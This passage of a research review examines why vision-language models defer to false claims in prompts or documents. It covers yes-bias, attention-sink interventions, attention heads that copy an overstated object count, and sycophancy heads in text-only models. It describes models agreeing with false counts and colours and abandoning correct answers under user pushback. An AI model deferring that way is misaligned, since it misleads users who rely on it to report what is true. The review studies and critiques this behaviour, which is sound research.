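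Chan and colleagues study the yes-bias, the tendency to answer yes to a yes-or-no question whatever the image shows. This differs slightly from deference because no user insists on anything, but when the correct answer is no, a model with a yes-bias still agrees with something false. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 95% of the prompts from Winoground, a set of captions that differ only in word order, although half the captions were wrong.

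Chan and colleagues divide the input into the system part (everything before the image, including the start token), the image and the user's question. They cite earlier work in which the system part often takes over 70% of the attention. They hypothesize that most of this attention is redundant and leaves too little for both the image and the question. They contrast this with an "image-centric" view, in which the only problem is a lack of attention to the image.

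Their main intervention removes all attention from the system part in the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers and gives it to the other two parts in proportion to their existing shares:

new share = old share + system share × old share / (image share + question share)

For example, if the system part has 0.70, the image 0.20 and the question 0.10, the new shares are 0.67 for the image and 0.33 for the question. Both grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In other versions, all the weight goes to one of them, or moves from the question to the image.

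The benchmarks pair nearly identical prompts, with yes correct for one and no for the other. BEAF, for example, uses photographs with an object digitally removed, and SugarCrepe changes small details in a caption. The table shows the percentage of prompts answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Original model | System to both | System to image | System to question | Question to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
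| BEAF | 82.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 85.8 |
| HallusionBench | 45.6 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 58.0 | 47.2 |
| NaturalBench | 60.2 | 66.0 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| SugarCrepe | 57.5 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| Winoground | 53.4 | 57.9 | 57.2 | 58.4 | 54.9 |
| MME | 79.0 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 61.3 | 78.2 |

(Chan and colleagues also give a baseline of 83.7 for BEAF in another comparison.)

Moving the system part's attention elsewhere helped on every benchmark except MME, whose questions are mostly about general matters such as landmarks and films. Moving it to the question worked best on four benchmarks and tied with moving it to the image on BEAF. Two existing methods that directly raise attention to the image gained at most about two points on any of the six benchmarks. Chan and colleagues conclude that the image can't be the only part that gets too little attention.

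That conclusion holds for the strong version of the image-centric view, but the comparison between sources is uneven. If the question has only 0.10 of the attention and the system part has 0.70, moving all of the question's share to the image adds 0.10, while moving the system part's share adds 0.70. The small gains from moving attention from the question to the image could reflect the smaller amount moved. Giving the system part's attention to the image alone did raise accuracy on five benchmarks.

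Removing attention to the system part without redistributing it changed accuracy by less than one point on every benchmark. This agrees with the evidence that sinks add little content. It also means the gains depend on amplifying what the model takes from the image and the question.

Chan and colleagues call attention redundant if removing it does no harm, and insufficient if adding more helps. By these definitions, attention to the question is both. Moving the system part's weight to the question raised accuracy on Winoground from 53.4% to 58.4%, and moving all the question's weight to the system part raised it to 55.1%. Even attention to the image counts as redundant, because moving all of it to the system part hardly affected the results. By layer 25 the model has probably collected most of what it needs from the prompt, so the definitions don't single out the system part as much as the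 hypothesis requires.

### Seeing better or saying no more often

The interventions made the model answer "no" more often. Sharing the system part's attention between the image and the question cut the rate of "yes" answers on HallusionBench from 90% to 60%, where "yes" is correct for 42% of questions. On Winoground, the rate fell from 95% to 75%.

Chan and colleagues think that system attention encourages the model to rely on a coarse overall impression of its input, which is enough for MME but not for prompts that differ in a detail. As evidence, they found that the model's internal representations of image and text became less alike after the intervention. In their test on POPE, the object benchmark, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1% when the absent objects were ones that would fit the scene, and fell from 90.4% to 88.7% when they were random.

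A shift towards answering no would produce the same pattern. In the harder part of POPE, the model answered yes too often, 57.9% of the time, and the intervention lowered this to 45.5%. In the random part, the rate started almost exactly right at 49.7% and fell to 42.0%. On MME, the model already said yes too rarely (42.3%, where 50% was correct), and the intervention lowered the rate to 29.0%. Accuracy rose when the rate of yes answers moved closer to the correct rate and fell when it moved away. Chan and colleagues do not report an AUROC for the model's preference for yes over no, which would separate the explanations because it doesn't depend on the threshold for answering yes.

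Chan and colleagues' own controls favour the simpler account. On NaturalBench, accuracy rose by almost six points on yes-or-no questions but only from 68.9% to 69.3% on questions with two lettered options. If the model had begun picking up finer detail, the lettered questions should have improved too. They also showed the model a pizza topped with strawberries and asked whether the scene was normal. The intervention changed the answer from yes to no, but the model's output described the topping as unusual both with and without the intervention.

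The effect is also limited to certain models. LLaVA-1.6-7B behaved much like LLaVA-1.5-7B, though its MME score fell from 75.7% to 40.6%, which is worse than guessing. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, splitting the system part's attention between image and question did not consistently help, but giving all of it to either one raised the HallusionBench score by about ten points. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the intervention never changed accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

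### Returning the attention to the question

If Jiao and colleagues are right that misleading text causes the problem, moving sink attention to the image should help, while moving it to the text should help little or make the model easier to deceive. Chan and colleagues expect moving it to the question to help too, and their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B support this. Those results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that attending to false words leads to agreement. The question itself contains the false proposition in half or more of their prompts, yet moving all the system part's attention to the question on HallusionBench lowered the rate of yes answers from 90% to 39%.

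Kang and colleagues obtained the opposite result with the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its accuracy on POPE fell from 84.8% to 70.0% when they gave the sinks' attention only to text, but rose to 85.9% when they gave it to the image instead. They suggest that the model already attends enough to text.

The two papers may disagree because they edited different layers. Kang and colleagues edited selected heads in every layer but the last, whereas Chan and colleagues edited all heads in the last eight layers. Chan and colleagues found that moving attention in the first half of the network was harmful regardless of which part of the input received it. That finding is still hard to reconcile with GasEraser, which works best in that half, although GasEraser moves only 40% of the text sinks' attention and only in some heads.

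A direct test would be to run GasEraser on GaslightingBench with the freed attention going to the question, and then to the false statement, instead of the image. If the model resisted about as well in either case, the benefit would come from disturbing the sinks or amplifying the rest of the input, not from extra attention to the image. Neither group reports this experiment.

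## A request that overstates the number of objects, and the heads that copy it

The sink experiments changed a model's attention and then checked its answers. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, which appeared in January 2026 and at the ACL conference in July, the researchers first looked for the attention heads that make a model repeat a false number, then removed them and measured attention to the image. They call the error prompt-induced hallucination, meaning that the model describes something the prompt mentions but the image doesn't show.

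### When models correct the number

The researchers tested LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B on CountBench, a set of pictures labelled with the number of objects in them. Each model first answered a neutral question, such as how many cats there are, and the researchers kept only the pictures it counted correctly. They then asked it to describe the cats, but overstated their number by one to five. A program took the first number in the reply that wasn't negated as the model's count, so "there are not eight waterlilies" didn't count as eight.

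With two to four objects, all three models mostly gave the true count. They still accepted the false number in about 20–40% of cases, usually when it was too high by only one. With five or more objects, they accepted it in close to 80–90% of cases, and the size of the overstatement made little difference. Models would describe 59 cats in a picture of nine. Even when a picture showed only two wine glasses, Qwen2-VL described 52, in 13 rows of 4.

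The 80–90% is a peak, at least for LLaVA-OneVision. That model repeated the false number in 42.6% of all its replies, and 56% of the pictures it had counted correctly contained five or more objects. Even if it never repeated the false number on the other pictures, its average on those with five or more objects was at most about 76%.

The researchers respond to the objection that a model asked to describe four waterlilies is only following instructions, since the request doesn't ask for a count. They reply that the request refers to objects "in the image" and that the models describe extra objects that aren't there. The 13 rows of glasses are also hard to explain as deference to the user.

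### Confidence in the true count

The researchers suspected that models follow the overstated count when they are uncertain of the true one. To check, they recorded the probability each model gave the true number under the neutral question. This probability was high for up to four objects and fell from five onward, as the neighbouring numbers became more likely.

The correlation between this probability and the model's behaviour under the false request was 0.37 for Qwen2-VL, 0.46 for Janus-Pro and 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. The researchers conclude that acceptance rises as confidence falls, which should give a negative correlation, but the published values are positive. They may have scored resistance instead of acceptance, or left out the minus sign. Based on the squared correlations, confidence accounts for about 14%, 21% and 1% of the variation.

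Confidence and acceptance also both change with the number of objects, so part of their correlation may come from something else about crowded pictures. Comparing pictures with the same count would help to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of crowding. Uncertainty cannot explain the larger errors. Uncertainty between eight and nine cats could help explain why a model accepts a user's claim that there are nine, but hardly why it accepts a claim of fifty-nine.

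### Removing the heads

To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output at every token with its average output over the whole sequence:

new output at each token = (sum of the head's outputs over all T tokens) / T

The head still adds a vector of typical size, but the vector no longer depends on the token, so it can't pass on which number the user wrote.

The researchers ablated each head in turn and counted how often the reply switched from the false number to the true one. Ablating the best single head corrected 49.0% of cases in LLaVA-OneVision, 38.9% in Qwen2-VL and 31.2% in Janus-Pro. When they ablated the best heads together, removing ten worked best in LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro. In Qwen2-VL, removing three corrected 67.1% of cases but removing ten corrected only 3.4%. The researchers think removing more heads interferes with the model's ability to write text in general.

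The table shows the results with the chosen heads, before and after ablation.

| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Repeats the false number | 42.6% → 1.4% | 56.5% → 3.2% | 64.1% → 10.2% |
| Gives the true count | 45.7% → 77.8% | 37.7% → 70.7% | 30.5% → 70.9% |
| Correct on the neutral question | 76.9% → 81.2% | 78.5% → 79.3% | 80.3% → 79.4% |

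Ablation nearly eliminated the false number, but the models didn't always give the true count instead. Replies that gave neither, many of them with no number at all, rose from 12% to 21% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 6% to 26% in Qwen2-VL and from 5% to 19% in Janus-Pro. Some of the improvement therefore came from the models becoming vaguer about numbers.

The same heads also affected replies about colour, which is a better test because the researchers had chosen the heads using counting. They asked the models to describe, for example, a purple banana when the picture showed a yellow one. Ablating the heads cut the share of replies that accepted the false colour from 99.0% to 4.8% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 79.7% to 20.3% in Qwen2-VL and from 85.2% to 44.6% in Janus-Pro. After ablation, 16% of LLaVA-OneVision's replies mentioned no colour.

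### A control with random heads

Removing any ten heads might make a model less likely to repeat the user's words, so a test of this kind needs random heads for comparison. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, included one. They ran five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions that presuppose an object the image doesn't contain, each paired with a neutral question about the same image. They measured how far a model leaned towards the false answer:

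hallucination advantage = log p(false answer) − log p(true answer)

They then replaced one head's activation in the misleading run with its activation in the neutral run. If the false answer's advantage fell, the head had been promoting that answer, and if it rose, the head had been suppressing it. All five models had both kinds of head. The promoting effects totaled about 1.5 times the suppressing effects and were spread over more heads.

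On 500 new questions, removing the driving heads lowered the rate of false answers, and removing the resisting heads raised it. Removing the same number of random heads, averaged over five draws, left the rate close to its original level. In the full results, removing the driving heads lowered the rate from 86.4% to 66.1% in LLaVA-7B but only from 28.8% to 22.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The heads evidently account for part of the behaviour, and that part is fairly small in the newer Qwen models.

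Whether five random draws are enough depends on the intervention. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, compared chosen sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B with many random sets from the same layers. When they blocked the heads' attention to the image, random sets had almost no effect on average, so they gave a steady baseline. When they instead forced heads to look at one part of the image, individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the chosen sets clearly beat its random sets.

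The experiment also shows that choosing heads by how much they attend to the image can be misleading. Blocking sets of heads whose attention from the prompt's last token fell most on the relevant part of the image did no more harm than blocking random sets. Blocking sets chosen by the attention from the question's words did more harm, and the two most effective sets lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12. This fits the earlier evidence that the answer can draw on the image through the question's tokens.

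### Where the copying heads are

Many of the influential heads in the counting study are in the first layer, including seven of LLaVA-OneVision's top ten and five of Qwen2-VL's. Three of Janus-Pro's top ten are in the first two layers. Li and colleagues, however, had traced deference to attention in the later layers. A first-layer head reads tokens that no earlier layer of the language model has processed, so it can only pass information on and can't use any comparison the model has made between the number in the request and the objects in the picture.

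LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use different vision encoders but the same language model, Qwen2. They share their two most influential heads and five of their top ten. Each model has hundreds of heads, so two random lists of ten would rarely share even one. The researchers infer that the copying mechanism comes mainly from the language model and was there before the image encoder was added.

"Copying" describes the behaviour better than it describes the heads. The requests always wrote the number as a digit, and 44.0% of Janus-Pro's replies contained a digit, nearly always the wrong one. After ablation, 2.8% of its replies contained a digit. But LLaVA-OneVision usually turned the false digit into a word, such as "four" for 4, so it carried over the meaning as well as the symbol.

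Attention maps of each model's top head don't make clear what these heads do either. In LLaVA-OneVision, the head attends almost entirely to nearby text. In Qwen2-VL, the same head attends to both text and image. Janus-Pro's top head attends mostly to image tokens, yet removing it made the model give the true count more often. In all three models, the researchers found no clear peak of attention on the number in the reply.

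Some evidence suggests that the heads also copy correct numbers. When the request gave the right count, ablating the heads lowered the probability that Qwen2-VL would write that count as a word by 32.6% but raised the probability of the digit by 13.6%. In LLaVA-OneVision, the probability of the word fell by 18%. The neutral question couldn't reveal this loss because it contains no number to copy. The ablated model might therefore be harder to convince when a user correctly points out a ninth cat it missed.

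Jiang and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy when they removed driving heads only if a detector detected a conflict between text and image. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within two points of the original in three models, but fell from 73.5% to 68.8% in InternVL3-8B and from 63.4% to 56.9% in LLaVA-7B.

### Attention to the image after ablation

The counting study also measured the visual attention share of the tokens in the reply. Ablation raised this share in all three models. The rise was mainly in early layers in LLaVA-OneVision, and it was smaller and in later layers in the other two. The table compares the largest rise in any layer with the changes in the answers.

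| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in the image's share | 0.121 | 0.053 | 0.037 |
| Fall in false numbers (points) | 41.2 | 53.3 | 53.9 |
| Fall as a proportion of the original rate | 97% | 94% | 84% |
| Rise in true counts (points) | 32.1 | 33.0 | 40.4 |
| Fall in false colours (points) | 94.3 | 59.5 | 40.6 |
| Change on the neutral question (points) | +4.4 | +0.8 | −0.9 |

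(LLaVA-OneVision's largest rise is in layer 2. The paper gives layers 27 and 22 for the other two models but contradicts itself about which belongs to which.)

Attention and answers move together in only some rows. The drop in false colours and the change on the neutral question both follow the same order across models as the rise in attention. The gain in true counts does not follow that order, since Janus-Pro has the smallest rise in attention and the largest gain. The drop in false numbers also fails to match when measured in points, but it matches as a proportion of the original rate. With only three models, two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six, so the matching rows are weak evidence.

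The sizes of the changes are also hard to compare across models. The researchers removed ten heads from each of two models but only three from the third, and picking the layer with the largest change favours a model like LLaVA-OneVision, whose change is concentrated in one place. Some of the rise may also be attention that moved away from a text sink, and Li and colleagues' comparison has the same problem.

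### Copying as the cause, attention as a consequence

These results allow a different explanation of why the model follows the false claim. Heads in the language model copy the claimed number from the request, and later layers build the reply around it. On this view, the model can follow the claim without first attending less to the image. If its attention to the image is low, that may be because it already has an answer from the text and is writing sentences to match.

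Ablation replaces a head's output without changing the weights of any other head, so the shift in attention towards the image in the remaining heads must result from the ablation. This shift might help the model find the true count, or it might be a by-product.

The change in attention could even result from the new answer, because the researchers measured attention from the words of the reply, which differ before and after ablation. A model describing the two real wine glasses has more in the picture to attend to than one inventing rows of them. Measuring attention at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, would avoid this problem.

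Janus-Pro fits the copying account best. Ablating the heads barely changed its attention to the image and didn't improve its ordinary counting, yet it gave the true count 40 points more often when the prompt overstated the number. The researchers conclude that ablation in this model mainly stops it from copying the format of the prompt and doesn't make it rely more on the image. LLaVA-OneVision best supports the opposite view, because ablation greatly increased its attention to the image and also improved its counting when the prompt wasn't misleading.

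*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* reports that attention to video drops under false counts, which is compatible with both accounts. One could choose between them by removing the copying heads while holding all other attention weights at their original values. If the model still recovered the true count, it wouldn't have needed the extra attention to the image. The counting study leaves such secondary effects to future work.

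Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence that models register the conflict even when they give the false answer. A simple classifier applied to the resisting heads distinguished misleading prompts from neutral ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. If the classifier is detecting the conflict, then the image reaches these heads and is outweighed later. But the two kinds of prompt differ in wording, so the classifier may partly be detecting the phrasing.

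### What text-only models add

Language models that receive no image also defer to users, so deference doesn't always require a loss of visual attention. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on factual questions. After the model answered, the user replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The researchers trained a linear classifier on each head's output to predict whether the model would abandon a correct answer. To steer the model away from giving in, they then added a vector to the outputs of the most predictive heads.

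Steering cut the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama, but only from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma. The percentages fit a test of about 164 questions, which would make Gemma's improvement about four answers. Some of Llama's improvement did not require special heads, because steering in a random direction lowered its rate to 42.7% and an instruction to stay truthful lowered it to 37.5%.

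To see what these heads respond to, Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 most predictive heads in Gemma with the 32 least predictive. While the model wrote its second answer, the most predictive heads attended mostly to the user's disagreement and to the model's own apology, such as "You are absolutely right". The least predictive heads spread their attention over the whole conversation. The researchers suggest that steering works by weakening the influence of the disagreement and apology, but they treat the attention patterns as only a correlation. These passages are also the most recent text, so heads that favour recent words would show a similar pattern.

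Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, ran a more direct causal test, again with text alone. They used questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly until the user named a wrong option. At each layer, they replaced the last token's hidden state with the hidden state from a run without the user's opinion. This began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12, but the model didn't settle on an answer until after layer 16. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options, so that the model had a good reason to give a different letter. In this control, the same replacement had no effect before layer 17.

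A small set of attention heads passes on the user's opinion several layers before the model picks its answer. Removing them greatly reduced agreement with the user and left accuracy on ordinary questions nearly intact, although in two other models the opinion was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten strongest heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. The heads score low on the usual tests for induction heads, which copy text that appeared earlier in the prompt.

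This may help reconcile the two image studies. Jiang and colleagues found their driving heads in the middle and deep layers, while the counting study found many of its heads in the first layer. If a claim enters early and the answer forms late, the two methods could have found heads from different stages of the same process. This is a guess, because the studies also used different models and different kinds of false claim, and the opinion heads in Llama are mostly well after the first layer.

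The safest idea to apply to images is that a language model can carry a user's claim into its answer without neglecting any picture. The particular heads carry over less well. When the user only expressed doubt and named no answer, Chen and colleagues found that just four of the ten strongest heads were the same, and several of the new ones seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Genadi and colleagues studied that kind of doubt, so the heads they found may have little to do with a request that contains a false number.

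## A false document beside the image: the paired test

The text-only experiments do not show whether a false claim lowers attention to an image. Basavaraj and Chandel tested this by giving four open models the same image and question twice, once with a true document and once with a false one. They also tested whether low attention to the image predicts which answers follow the false claim. This is the most direct test of both hypotheses so far, although the claim comes from a retrieved document and not from a user.

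### Two documents that differ in one answer

The benchmark has 200,000 questions about everyday photographs, divided evenly between objects, colours and positions, with short answers from fixed lists. Every model answered the same 2,000 questions. The false document is the true caption with only the answer changed, for example from "on" to "under".

Basavaraj and Chandel read the attention of the last prompt token in every layer and leave out everything before the image:

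visual share = attention on the image / (attention on the image + attention on the text after the image)

The two documents have the same length, so the false one can't lower the image's share of attention just by adding words. The replacement word may be one token longer or shorter than the original, but these differences go in both directions and should mostly cancel out.

Leaving out the earlier tokens removes the start token and the system prompt, where the strongest text sinks usually are. The measure should be nearly free of sinks in InternVL3-8B, because Zhang and colleagues found that model's text sink in the system prompt and hardly any visual sinks. In the other three models, some sinks may remain in the image or in the document's punctuation. These sinks appear with both documents, so their effect cancels out in the comparison unless the false document changes how much attention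 they receive.

Excluding the tokens before the image also changes the scale of the measured share. If those tokens receive 60% of the last token's attention, the image and the later text receive the other 40%, so a change of 0.038 in the measured share is only about 0.015 of the last token's total attention.

### Attention to the image when the document is wrong

For each item, the attention shift is the visual share with the true document minus the visual share with the false one. A negative shift means the model gave the image more attention when the document was false. The table also shows how well a low visual share predicts that the answer follows the false document, and how often each model's answers followed it.

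| Model | Shift, all layers | Shift, late layers | AUROC of low visual share | Follows the false document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | −0.012 | −0.038 | 0.69 | 35% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −0.013 | −0.039 | 0.77 | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −0.006 | −0.011 | 0.71 | 62% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | +0.005 | +0.010 | 0.77 | 70% |

Three of the four models gave the image more attention when the document was false. LLaVA-0.5B, which is less than a tenth the size of the others, gave it very slightly less. The confidence intervals are narrow (−0.040 to −0.036 for InternVL3's late layers), so the direction of these shifts is not due to chance in the choice of items.

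If "late layers" means the last third of the network, where Basavaraj and Chandel locate the effect, those layers account for nearly all of the shift in InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL, and for somewhat more than half of it in the two LLaVA models. Li and colleagues had attributed sycophancy to a lack of attention to the image in these layers. But a false document raised attention to the image there in three models, two of which still followed the document on about half of the items or more.

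Basavaraj and Chandel explain this by saying that these models attend to the image more when the two sources disagree. That is plausible, but the false documents are also edited sentences, and odd wording might itself shift attention. For example, replacing "cat" with "horse" in a caption about a windowsill produces a sentence to which a language model would assign a low probability. One could check this by putting the same unedited sentence beside a photograph it describes and beside one it doesn't.

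The model's choice of answer could also cause the shift. The late layers may attend to the word in the document that the model is about to write. When the document is false and the model answers from the image, that word isn't in the document, so less attention goes to the text. If so, the shift would be largest in models that mostly stay with the image, as it is here. A test would compare the shift on items where the model followed the image with the shift where it followed the document. Basavaraj and Chandel plot the visual share separately for these two groups, but only with the false document present.

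One experiment with medical images found a shift in the other direction. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) gave models a chest X-ray with either its own report or a mismatched one. In InternVL2-8B, attention from the text to the image was lower with a mismatched report. The effect was weak, with an AUROC of 0.438, meaning a mismatched pair had less attention on the image than a matched pair about 56% of the time. The reports also differed by far more than one word, and if the mismatched ones tended to be longer, the added length alone could produce a drop of this size.

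Eldagla and colleagues asked four models whether an X-ray supported or contradicted its report, or was inconclusive, and none ever chose "contradicts" for a mismatched report. InternVL2-8B answered that the image supported the report for 97.3% of the abnormal X-rays shown with a normal report. Yet a simple classifier on its hidden states separated matched from mismatched pairs with an AUROC of 0.638. The researchers conclude that the model registers the mismatch as uncertainty and gives less weight to the image. The attention effect comes from one model and whole-report swaps, so it is weak evidence against the results from the three models whose attention shifted the other way in the more tightly controlled test.

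### Which answers follow the document

The AUROC measures how well visual share separates items where the model followed the document from items where it followed the image, not the effect of the claim. For InternVL3, an AUROC of 0.69 means that if we randomly pick one item of each kind, the one where it followed the document has the lower visual share 69 times in 100. The two groups overlap a great deal. If visual share were normally distributed with the same spread in each group, their averages would be only about 0.7 standard deviations apart.

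With 699 items in one group and 1,301 in the other, the standard error of the AUROC is roughly 0.013, so sampling error doesn't explain the association, which appears in all four models. Basavaraj and Chandel averaged the share over all layers for this test, but the shift is mainly in the late layers, so the AUROC for those layers alone could be higher or lower.

A model can attend to the image more when the document is false and still follow the document mostly on the items where it attends to the image least. In an invented example, a model has to name the colour of a bus in two photographs. The false document raises the visual share by 0.04 in both, from 0.50 to 0.54 when the bus fills the frame and from 0.30 to 0.34 when it is far away. The model gives the right colour for the near bus but copies the false colour for the distant one, where its visual share is lower.

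In this example, only differences between the photographs predict deference, and those differences existed before anyone changed the document. The real data could work the same way. If the visual share measured with the *true* document predicted deference to the false document as well as the share measured with the false one, the false claim's effect on attention would have no part in the prediction. A second useful test would check whether the few items on which attention to the image fell are the ones on which the model deferred to the false document. Basavaraj and Chandel report neither result.

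Matching the length of the two documents doesn't remove the effect of length from the AUROC, which compares different items whose captions vary in length. A long caption lowers the visual share whether or not it is false. Questions about position might also attract less attention to the image and be harder than questions about objects, so the AUROC might partly reflect the mixture of questions. Computing the AUROC within each question type, and for documents of similar length, would show how much of the association remains.

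### The four models side by side

Among the four models, those that followed the false document more often tended to have smaller shifts in attention towards the image. InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL had the largest increases in attention to the image and followed the document on 35% and 47% of items. LLaVA-1.6 had a small increase and followed it on 62%, and LLaVA-0.5B had a small decrease and followed it on 70%. This pattern does not by itself show that models resist a false document by attending more to the image.

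Four models are too few to support that conclusion. Of the 24 ways to order them, four match the order of text-following at least as closely as the late-layer shifts do, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well, in this direction, one time in six. The models also differ in size and language model, and two come from the same family. The AUROCs don't follow the order of text-following. They are the same for Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-0.5B, which follow the document at very different rates and shift in opposite directions.

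The attention shifts also seem too small to explain the differences in how often the models follow the document. The late-layer shifts of Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-0.5B differ by about 0.05, while their rates of following the document differ by 23 percentage points. A small change in attention could have a large effect if it happened in the right heads, but an average over heads can't show whether it did.

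Newer models vary even more. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 adopted a false text about an image in 92.0% of cases and Qwen3-Instruct in 14.2%. Basavaraj and Chandel tested one closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 500 of the items. Its accuracy fell from 96.8% with a true document to 60.2% with a false one. Of the items it got right with the true document, it followed the false one on 34.1%, almost the same as InternVL3's 34.8%.

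### Pairs with the image and the document swapped

A model may repeat a document's claim because it is following the document or because it prefers that answer whatever the source. To separate these explanations, Basavaraj and Chandel matched items into 816 flip pairs. For example, one item might combine an image of a cat with a document that claims a dog, and the other an image of a dog with a document that claims a cat. A model that says "dog" and then "cat" has followed the document both times, while one that says "cat" and then "dog" has followed the image both times. A model that says "dog" in both cases has followed the document once and the image once, which Basavaraj and Chandel attribute to a prior preference for the concept.

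The last column of the table gives the share of same-answer pairs expected if the model followed the document on a fixed proportion of these items, independently of the partner item and with no preference for any concept. This column is not from their paper.

| Model | Document both times | Image both times | Same answer both times | Same answer, expected without any preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
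| InternVL3-8B | 15% | 52% | 33% | 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 18% | 47% | 35% | 46% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 41% | 19% | 41% | 47% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 56% | 16% | 28% | 42% |

On Basavaraj and Chandel's interpretation, 28% to 41% of pairs reflect a preference for a concept and not for text. A test in one direction only would count about half of these same-answer pairs as following the text, because exactly one item in each pair follows the document. Basavaraj and Chandel overstate this when they say it would count all of them. The effect still matters for the models that mostly stay with the image. In InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL, about half of the items where the model followed the document belong to same-answer pairs.

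A real preference for certain concepts should make same-answer pairs more common than they would be if choices were independent, but they are less common in all four models. Same-answer pairs can also arise without any such preference when one photograph is clear and the other is not. If the cat is easy to see and the dog is half hidden, a model could answer "cat" from the clear image and "cat" again from the document beside the unclear image.

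These figures don't rule out a preference, because some pairs may be easy for the model throughout and others hard throughout, which would lower the number of same-answer pairs and could hide a preference. The evidence for one would be stronger if the model chose the same concept over its rival across many different photographs. The flip pairs do show that an answer that matches the document is weak evidence that the model trusts documents, and the AUROC test counts every such answer as a positive case.

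### Hard items and unsure models

The most important gap in the prediction result is the lack of a control for item difficulty. Low attention could go with deference only because small or blurred objects lead to both.

Basavaraj and Chandel tried a rule that discards the answer given with documents whenever it disagrees with the answer given from the image alone. The rule's accuracy must equal the accuracy from the image alone, which works out at about 73% for InternVL3, 74% for Qwen2-VL, 75% for LLaVA-1.6 and 68% for LLaVA-0.5B. So the models answer roughly a quarter to a third of the items wrongly from the image alone. With a true document, all four score 92.5% or more.

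These failures could account for much of InternVL3's text-following, since it followed the false document on 35% of items and failed without a document on about 27%. They can't account for most of LLaVA-1.6's. Even if LLaVA-1.6 followed the document on every item it couldn't answer from the image, the items where it followed the document despite being able to answer would still make up about 37% of the total. This is approximate, because the text-following count appears to come from a two-option question and the accuracy from open questions. Restricting the AUROC to items the model answers correctly from the image alone would be a simple improvement and would match the definition of deference.

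In *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026; not the group that built MM-SY) tried to control for difficulty by keeping only questions that a model answered correctly in all five trials with a truthful text beside the image. But a truthful text contains the answer, so a model could pass all five trials by reading it, even if it can't see what the question asks about.

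They also converted the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the two competing answers, which gives more direct evidence of whether the image was lost. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, on the questions where the model ended up following a false text, the image's answer was on average ahead in the early and middle layers, and the text's answer overtook it late. In 85% of these failures the main change of prediction was towards the text, while in 89% of the successes it was towards the image or neutral. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since a model that ends on the text's answer after favouring the image's must have moved towards the text. But the image's answer doesn't appear in the false text, so its early lead suggests that information from the image reached the middle of the network.

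Basavaraj and Chandel also don't compare the visual share with a plain measure of confidence, although they collected one. For every item, they measured the log-odds between the image's answer and the document's answer in four conditions: with both sources, with only the image, with the document and a blank grey picture, and with neither. Subtracting the last from the others gives the evidence from each source. They then fitted a weight to each kind of evidence:

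evidence with both = (image weight × image evidence) + (text weight × text evidence)

An ideal observer who treats the sources as independent would give both a weight of 1. The image and text weights were 0.90 and 0.61 for InternVL3, 0.75 and 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, 0.63 and 0.78 for LLaVA-1.6, and 0.59 and 0.78 for LLaVA-0.5B. The ratio of text weight to image weight ranks the models in the same order as their rates of following the document. This match is less informative than it looks, because the weights and the rates both come from the same kind of answer preference.

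A model can follow the text without giving it more weight than the image, if the text's evidence is stronger. Suppose, as an invented example, that the image favours its answer by 2 units of log-odds and the document favours its own by 3. With Qwen2-VL's weights, the image contributes 1.5 and the document 2.1, so the model follows the document by a margin of 0.6, even though it gives the image slightly more weight.

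In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) found that this kind of sum predicts behaviour well. They tested four other open models on 2,765 questions with conflicting passages and images, blurring the images or replacing words in the passages to varying degrees. Two fitted weights, combined with each model's answers when it had only one source, accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in how strongly it favoured either answer. A rule that followed the more confident source accounted for 45% to 61%. They conclude that much of what earlier work called blind faith in text comes from stronger evidence in the text.

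Those percentages aren't comparable with an AUROC, and they come partly from images blurred until they were useless. But they make the model's confidence from the image alone the obvious alternative to attention as a predictor. If the visual share didn't improve the prediction once that confidence was known, low attention would mostly just indicate that the model couldn't make out the picture.

The paper is a preprint. Basavaraj and Chandel ran the three larger models only with weights compressed to 4 bits, so the attention figures may differ somewhat from those of the original models. The shifts in attention should be less affected than the absolute values because they compare conditions within the same compressed model.

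### From documents to users

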